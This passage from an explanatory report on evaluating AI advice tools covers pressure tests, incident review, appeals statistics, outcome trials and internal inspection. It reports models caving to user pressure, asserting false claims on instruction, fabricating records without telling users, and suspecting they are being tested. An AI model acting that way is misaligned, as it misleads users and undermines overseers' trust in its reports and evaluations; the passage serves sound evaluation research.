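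The test should apply realistic pressure. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, a user suggested a wrong answer, and the four versions changed a correct answer to an incorrect one at rates between 3.0% and 9.7%. Repeated objections did much more damage, though that test used different questions. Newer models are not always better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert false claims when the harm seemed low.

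### Incidents, complaints and appeals

Incident review starts with a known failure and works back to the check that should have caught it, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update. In a separate case, involving a model that worked alone for long periods, OpenAI turned observed failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer in real use, so a test can remain useful as a target when it closely resembles the failures that matter. But reviewers can only learn from failures that someone noticed. OpenAI also uses AI auditors to search for hidden ones, and Infobae reports that they found models that had fabricated records without telling the user.

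Complaints and appeals add the views of people who never rate the advice, such as refused applicants. They can reveal harms that the rubric omits, but they are a poor measure of how common those harms are. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims after advice from a tool, 50 people appeal and 20 win. At least 20 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, and the true number could be far higher if people did not know they could appeal. The 40% success rate among appeals is not the error rate for all refusals. Sycophantic advice may produce few complaints because the person who received it was pleased.

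### Outcome trials

A randomised trial can measure whether people are better off with the advice, regardless of whether they liked it. In a small trial by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions. A language model graded the final emails without information about which version was used, and its grades showed no detectable difference in quality. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Trials work best for common outcomes or large effects, and treatment failures in the Kenyan trial were rare.

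### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs of misalignment that its answers may not reveal. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of test transcripts. Counting only the suspicions it put into words could therefore underestimate how often the model suspected a test.

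These methods may detect only the kinds of fault researchers already know how to produce. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance at recognising the misleading answers that had emerged from their own training. Examining a model's internals also requires access that a hospital using a commercial model over the internet usually lacks. The hospital must then rely on what the developer or an outside evaluator publishes.
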